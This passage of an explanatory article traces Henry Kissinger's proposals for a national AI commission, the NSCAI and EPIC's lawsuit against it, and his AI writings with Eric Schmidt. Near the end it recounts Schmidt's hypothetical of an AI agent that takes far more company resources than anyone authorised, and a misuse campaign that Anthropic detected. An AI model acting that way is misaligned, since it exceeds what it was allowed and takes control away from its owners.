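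Schmidt and colleagues did address values in the report. They asked for stronger oversight of AI in policing and intelligence, more openness about its use, and a way for people to seek redress when a government system harms them. They also wanted "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning good grounds to believe that the systems work as designed. They argued for this mainly on practical grounds, saying that leaders will not adopt unreliable systems, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. Kissinger's three concerns went beyond reliability, since a perfectly reliable system could still weaken human judgment or give answers that nobody understood.

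The commissioners insisted on human control most firmly for nuclear weapons. They recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of these weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also recommended talks with competitors on how AI might destabilise a crisis. Both ideas fit what Kissinger had told the conference about restraint and miscalculation, and they are the recommendations closest to his views. But many arms-control specialists held the same views, so the similarity does not establish that he influenced the report.

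The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the country's interest. It argued that well-tested systems could comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander had authorised their use. Schmidt and colleagues also warned that people could not keep up with cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without help from machines, and that facing such attacks without AI was "an invitation to disaster". This warning is a serious reply to anyone who wants to keep every decision in human hands, but it also describes the situation Kissinger feared, in which competition forces people to rely on decisions made too fast for them to check.

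The *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that opens NSCAI's report quotes Kissinger on what Schmidt and Work call his "classic dilemma of statecraft": leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough, that freedom has often gone. The line is not from his 2018 essay. Schmidt and Work used it to argue that America should act before its "room for maneuver" shrank any further. Kissinger was just as urgent in the essay, but there he wanted the country to study AI without delay.

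Congress adopted much of the commission's advice, often before the final report came out. The House's defense bill for fiscal year 2021 included 11 provisions based on the commission's early recommendations, most of them about hiring and training people with AI skills. Schmidt and colleagues thanked Congress for enacting "a number" of their proposals in that year's law. Stefanik and Representative Jim Langevin then won nearly a dozen more amendments in the House committee's next defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The amendments covered topics including new kinds of contract and goals for military readiness. One required a Pentagon strategy for competing in the information environment, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

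In 2022 Congress also provided about $52 billion for domestic chipmaking and research. The commission had urged something similar, but so had the chip industry. A commission gains this kind of influence through a narrow mandate, draft legislation and sponsors on the right committees. A commission of thinkers with a national vision would have found it much harder to get anything into a defense bill.

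### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

The NSCAI did much of its early work in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, sued for access to the commission's records and meetings. EPIC alleged that by then the commission had met at least 13 times and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any agendas or minutes.

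The government replied that the NSCAI was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that the act covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and that Congress had described the commission in nearly the same words, which Trump had objected to when he signed the law. Elsewhere in that law, Congress had exempted a cybersecurity commission from the act, so it knew how to grant an exemption.

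One precedent McFadden discussed was a 1980 Supreme Court decision that telephone notes Kissinger made as an assistant to President Nixon were not agency records. McFadden explained that this line of cases protects some advisers within the White House, but the NSCAI was not part of the White House. A commission that a president ran from the White House, which is one way to carry out Kissinger's proposal, might therefore have had a better claim to keep its records private.

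In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC on June 1, holding that the NSCAI was also an advisory committee and so had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. He dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because that law applies only to bodies with "substantial independent authority" and the NSCAI had none. The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020), and by then it had handed over thousands of pages. EPIC settled the case in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021).

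Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless told Congress in March 2021 that they had "operated in a transparent manner" over the previous two years. That was broadly true of about the last eight months, but for the earlier period it is hard to reconcile with the judge's account, which repeated EPIC's charge that the commission had worked "almost entirely in secret".

The members' employers were a further problem. Defense One (2021) asked whose values the final report represented when Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business all had seats on a commission of 15. Horvitz answered that the commission had involved academics and civil-society groups, and that he had abstained from work on some recommendations. Abstaining was a reasonable precaution for one commissioner, but the concern remains because the commission advised the government to build a national research infrastructure that included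 cloud computing, which all four companies sell.

Schmidt's position raised the same difficulty. When he testified in September 2020, Langevin introduced him as a technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He was advising a company that stood to gain from government spending on AI while leading the commission that recommended more of it. That does not mean his advice was bad, and few people without industry experience could have understood the technology as well. The members were also federal employees for the life of the commission, a status that normally carries conflict-of-interest rules. Still, Kissinger had lost the chairmanship of the September 11 commission over a similar question.

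### What presidents set up instead

Two later bodies that advised the White House on AI also lacked the humanistic mandate that Kissinger wanted. The National AI Advisory Committee, which first met in 2022, included academics, civil-society groups and companies, but Congress had ordered its creation and the commerce secretary chose its members. The White House AI Council, which President Biden created by executive order in October 2023, consisted of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials.

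Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Within days he re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has outside members but covers every field of science. One of its two chairs was Michael Kratsios, who had spoken for the administration at the 2018 White House meeting on AI.

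## Kissinger's later work on AI with Eric Schmidt

In his nineties, Kissinger studied AI in private seminars with Eric Schmidt, and they wrote two books and several articles with other co-authors. Kissinger also returned more than once to the idea of a commission, though his later versions gave philosophers a smaller role.

### How the partnership began

Early in his tenure as Google's chief executive, which began in 2001, Schmidt invited Kissinger to the company's headquarters. *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026) reports that Kissinger promptly told the staff that Google was "a threat to the world's civilization". Kissinger later explained to TIME that he did not want one company to have a monopoly on supplying information, least of all one that could adjust that information to what the public wanted or found plausible. Schmidt introduced him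 to the people behind the algorithms to show him that their choices were not arbitrary, but Kissinger still feared that a private organisation had so much power.

The visit helps to explain the passage on search engines in Kissinger's 2018 essay, which Boing Boing's reviewer thought had little to do with AI. Kissinger seems to have formed his complaint about search engines at Google, years before he took an interest in AI. When he described it to TIME, he said "the truth became relative", which is almost the wording of the essay.

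Blum writes that Kissinger and Schmidt became fast friends after the visit. But Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he still did not know Schmidt very well when Schmidt stopped him from leaving the conference session on AI. Their friendship probably came more from their work on AI than from the quarrel about Google.

After the conference, Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people, who met every three or four weeks. He and Kissinger later brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year to work out how to write their ideas down. Schmidt and Huttenlocher knew the technology, while Kissinger contributed history, philosophy and a distrust of Schmidt's optimism. In Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt '76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation*,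 Schmidt recalls Kissinger retorting that "everything you're saying is inconsistent with any historical record".

### *The Metamorphosis*

Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher published their first joint article, "The Metamorphosis," in *The Atlantic* in August 2019. They called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and argued that trying to halt it would cede the future to bolder people. They therefore wanted society to ask how AI would change human thought and culture, and to adapt.

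The joint article also corrected Kissinger's worst technical mistake. In 2018 he had written that AI "establishes its own objectives", but the article states that it has no "independently developed intent or goals". Kissinger still worried mainly that people were handing their judgment over to machines that could not explain themselves.

The three saw an obstacle to arms control for AI. Cold War arms control depended on each side disclosing what it had, but a secret AI capability is most valuable while the rival does not know about it, so a government that disclosed it in negotiations would lose that advantage. Kissinger faced the same problem later, when he turned to diplomacy.

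They asked very little of governments and did not mention a commission. Their ideas included auditing AI systems, requiring people to take part in high-stakes decisions such as reading X-rays, and founding a field of AI ethics modeled on bioethics. They also considered programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, which is odd given that they wanted more philosophy, unless the aim was to make users think for themselves.

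### *The Age of AI* and its reviewers

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published *The Age of AI* in November 2021. In its last chapter, *AI and the Future*, they argue that each time people use AI, they can confine it, work with it as a partner or defer to it. Deferring makes sense if a program spots breast cancer earlier and more accurately than a doctor, while military uses need strict limits. In their view, a whole society cannot forgo AI, partly because a leader could hardly refuse to deploy it once an opponent had.

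Kissinger and Schmidt wanted governments to negotiate limits with universities and companies, and outsiders to be able to check and correct what AI systems do. They believed no system should take an irrevocable action without human supervision. They also called for a concept of arms control for AI and a permanent dialogue among the great powers.

The chapter also revises Kissinger's account of history. According to the book, printing produced the philosophical insights of the Enlightenment as well as spreading them, which removes a contradiction in the 2018 essay.

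Some reviewers praised the book. Nye (2021), a Harvard political scientist, called it "fascinating", as did a reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's education centre. Glenn (2023), writing for the Army War College, recommended it as a "short, effective primer" but thought readers who knew the subject would find little new. Publishers Weekly also called it a primer, but described it as "stolid and unimaginative".

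Marc Rotenberg made a more serious charge in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Rotenberg, who was running EPIC when it sued the NSCAI, admired the 2018 essay and its warning that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people do. He complained that this warning was "nowhere to be found" in the book. That goes too far, because Kissinger and his two co-authors warn in the last chapter that competition could compel countries to deploy AI without time to assess the risks. But the tone had changed since the essay. They wrote that "we may have no choice but to foster AI" and, in a passage Rotenberg singled out, that failing to use a machine that outperforms people might come to seem "perverse or even negligent".

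The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* mostly agreed with Rotenberg and blamed the change on Schmidt and Huttenlocher. But Kissinger himself told TIME that AI "cannot be eliminated", so they had not simply overruled him. The Nation's critic also thought Kissinger and Schmidt were the wrong people to lead the conversation, because of Kissinger's record in Cambodia and Chile and because Schmidt still owned about 1 percent of Google's stock. The objection to Schmidt's stake has held up well, but the critic's view that AI's big benefits never quite arrive has not, since ChatGPT came out less than a year later.

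In a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Sutherlin (2023) quoted the book's call for governments, universities and companies to establish limits and asked how they would do so.

### From eminent thinkers to "respected figures"

The three came closest to an answer late in the last chapter, where they revived Kissinger's proposal. They thought the national effort on AI would go much better, and might only work, if a small group of "respected figures" from the top of government, business and the universities led it. This "group or commission" would have at least two functions: to keep the country "intellectually and strategically competitive in AI" and to raise awareness of AI's cultural implications at home and abroad. It should also be ready to work with existing national and local groups.

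The later proposal included business leaders but gave the president no role and named no one else to appoint members. In 2018 Kissinger had wanted the country to study AI "above all" in relation to humanistic traditions, but the later proposal listed competitiveness first and culture second. It reserved no seat for a philosopher, although the co-authors wrote elsewhere in the chapter that the AI age needed "its own Descartes, its own Kant".

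They also repeated, nearly word for word, Kissinger's claim that the United States had not yet "systematically explored" AI as a nation. This was hard to defend by November 2021, because Schmidt's own commission, the NSCAI, had published a 756-page final report eight months earlier. The passage does not mention the report. The claim is fair only if it means that nobody had studied AI's effects on culture and thought, which the NSCAI largely did not cover.

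Kissinger was vaguer in conversation. When the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked him that December how to begin dealing with the uncertainty, he first suggested a group of "leading personalities", assembled "on a national basis", because nobody could predict exactly which issues would arise. He did not say who would assemble it. He also said that companies should study the implications of their discoveries and that governments should talk to each other, above all the United States and China. He had told TIME that the country needed "a number of little groups that ask questions", like the professors who worked out the idea of arms control, a model that does not require a president.

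Schmidt said at the same event that no single commission or government report would be enough. He wanted economists, philosophers, biologists and anthropologists to join the computer scientists, a list closer to the spirit of the 2018 essay than the book's list was. Kissinger still had his original purpose in mind. In his last answer, he said his deepest concern was that people would let AI do their final thinking for them. He did not know how to keep the human mind self-reliant, and he wanted "leading people" to work on it.

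### A private successor to two projects

On October 5, 2021, as the NSCAI's mandate ran out, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he had founded to recommend ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) identifies the think tank's inspiration as the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger directed.

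The Rockefeller family's foundation paid for that earlier project. An overall panel of prominent citizens included the physicist Edward Teller, the publisher Henry Luce, the union leader Jacob Potofsky and Theodore Hesburgh, the priest who ran the University of Notre Dame. It supervised smaller panels on subjects such as military strategy, foreign economic policy, education and the moral framework of national purpose. The panels discussed papers by staff and outside experts and issued reports. The military panel published first, in January 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for higher defense spending. The reports later appeared together as *Prospect for America* (1961).

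This was probably the closest Kissinger came to running the kind of commission he proposed in 2018. It brought together eminent people from many fields to think about national purpose, and some of them also considered moral questions.

The SCSP took its name from the Rockefeller project, but Schmidt recruited from a narrower circle, and its people and subject came mostly from the NSCAI. His fellow board members were Robert Work, his vice chair at the NSCAI; Nadia Schadlow, who had questioned Kissinger on stage at the NSCAI's conference; Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the NSCAI's staff, became chief executive.

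Kissinger endorsed the SCSP's launch, saying in the announcement that without "deep analysis and urgent action" Americans would not shape their own destiny. He hoped it would help the country understand where technology was taking it and define what leaders must do to protect "a peaceful and democratic future". He did not mention philosophy in the announcement, though in 2018 he had worried that technology was advancing without one.

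A footer on the press release states that the SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Such a foundation can start work at once, choose its own questions and continue for as long as it has money. But Congress did not set the SCSP's task or choose its board, and no committee has to respond to its reports. The open-meeting and records laws that EPIC used against the NSCAI do not apply to it, nor do the ethics rules for federal employees. Schmidt both funds and leads the SCSP, and he has large investments in the industry it studies. The Rockefeller project had a similar weakness, since its patron was a politician who wanted to be president.

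### ChatGPT and arms control

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher responded in The Wall Street Journal with *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. They thought generative AI posed a philosophical and practical challenge on a scale not seen since the start of the Enlightenment. People can check each step of a scientific argument, but they cannot retrace how a language model reached its answer. The three called mainly for guiding principles, without which they feared either domination or anarchy. Gizmodo mocked them for being so impressed by a program that "can't do elementary level arithmetic", though later models can.

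That October, a few weeks before his death, Kissinger turned to diplomacy in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). The article begins with how the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. The two powers found some shared interests, such as keeping the bomb from spreading to other states. More ambitious plans failed, including President Truman's 1946 offer to hand America's nuclear weapons to an international authority, which the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison grouped Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development with such plans, because in their view no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

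Kissinger and Allison did not think that nuclear arms control could simply be copied for AI, because private companies lead its development, rivals can hardly observe its use, and the technology moves too fast for decades of negotiation. But only the United States and China could then train the most advanced models, which gave them a brief chance to set limits together. Kissinger and Allison wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers in private around the time of a summit in San Francisco that November. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow.

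The Nixon Foundation reports that Kissinger, at the age of 100, was also personally trying to start talks between the US and Chinese governments on limiting AI weapons. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials on both sides had their own reasons for wanting the talks, so it is hard to say how much Kissinger contributed.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised a good objection, that Washington was asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Kissinger's own partner, Schmidt, had told the Council on Foreign Relations that restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment was "a good decision", and his commission had recommended tighter controls. Kissinger had raised another difficulty at the Council, that a country warning its adversary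 about a danger may teach the adversary something it had not yet developed.

Kissinger still wanted a national commission, however. In the same article, he and Allison asked the president and Congress to establish one that would propose mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before releasing them.

| | 2018 essay | 2021 book | 2023 article |
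|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | The president | Not stated | The president and Congress |
| Members | "Eminent thinkers" | Leading figures from government, business and academia | Former leaders from the private sector, Congress, the military and intelligence |
| Main task | Help develop "a national vision" | Keep the country competitive and raise awareness of cultural effects | Propose mandatory safeguards |

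Kissinger's article with Allison was the most practical version of his proposal. They named who would create the commission, said what it would produce and asked for rules that companies would have to obey, which Kissinger had not done in 2018. It was also the least philosophical version. They listed no scholars among the members and recommended the NSCAI as a model, crediting it with giving direction to the military and intelligence agencies in "the AI rivalry with China". They kept one part of the original proposal almost unchanged, asking each leading AI company to set up a group to study the human and geopolitical implications of its work.

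### *Genesis*

Kissinger wrote his last book, *Genesis*, with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former research and strategy chief. He finished the final chapter the week before he died on November 29, 2023, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. The book came out a year later.

The three considered what happens when machines know more than the people who govern. Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts their comparison to the Aztecs, who supposedly took the Spanish invaders of 1519 for gods. Many historians now doubt that story, but it illustrates the fear Kissinger raised in 2018, that people will revere an intelligence they cannot understand. *Genesis* also asks whether people should change themselves to keep up with AI or make AI more like people. Kissinger and his co-authors preferred to make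 the machines fit human values, and they tried to define human dignity to give designers a goal. This is closer to the "guiding philosophy" Kissinger had asked for than anything a commission produced. At the launch, Schmidt said that governments and their doctrines were "not ready" and left the book's open questions to graduate students.

Reviewers disagreed about the book's tone. Reiss (2025), in The Spectator, felt "a deep foreboding" and wondered whether the world was sleepwalking towards disaster. Kirkus Reviews noted the book's optimism and expected readers to be puzzled by its promise of a golden age without poverty or the need to work. It also pointed out that a machine that always made the correct choice would appeal to autocrats. Smith, a Times of Israel blogger, suspected the optimism reflected the authors' interests.

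### Schmidt after Kissinger's death

Schmidt has continued to promote Kissinger's ideas, sometimes giving him too much credit. At the Nixon Library in March 2025, he said that "none of us were talking about" AI's impact on governance, society and identity until Kissinger entered the field. That cannot be right, because Eric Horvitz, who served on Schmidt's commission, had set up a hundred-year study of such questions in 2014.

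The same month, Schmidt warned against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He did so with Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports their view that such a race could backfire. They argued that a rival would sabotage the project rather than let one country win, and they hoped this threat would deter both sides, much as the prospect of mutual destruction had in the Cold War. In 2021 Schmidt had said the United States should make sure it got there first. His new position was closer to Kissinger's because he now saw the race itself as a danger.

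Schmidt wrote *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* for TIME in November 2025, two years after his friend's death. He credited Kissinger with understanding the stakes and described three advances that he thought were dangerous in combination. Models could reason through a problem step by step, agents could carry out plans on their own, and developers were publishing models that anyone could download and modify. Schmidt imagined a business owner who leaves an agent to improve a supply chain overnight and finds that it has taken far more of the company's resources than anyone authorised. He noted that governments had once agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that nothing similar existed for AI. He called for new "technical, institutional, or ethical" ways to keep people in command but did not propose a commission.

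Schmidt's essay describes how attackers used a product from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to infiltrate dozens of targets, and how Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. In that passage, he disclosed that he has invested in Anthropic. The disclosure was proper, and the example hardly promotes the company's product, but his investment gives the best-known interpreter of Kissinger's warnings about AI a financial interest in one of the firms building it.

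Schmidt and Allison discussed Kissinger's ideas at Harvard a few days later, according to Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*. In January 2026 Schmidt told Blum that Kissinger believed periods of major change "demand responsibility and action, not detachment", and that this shaped his own approach to AI. By then Schmidt was also building power plants and data centres in West Texas, through a company he had co-founded, to "keep America competitive". Kissinger had also wanted action, but had told the Council on Foreign Relations that a technological edge was not decisive "if you can't explain to yourself what its use is".
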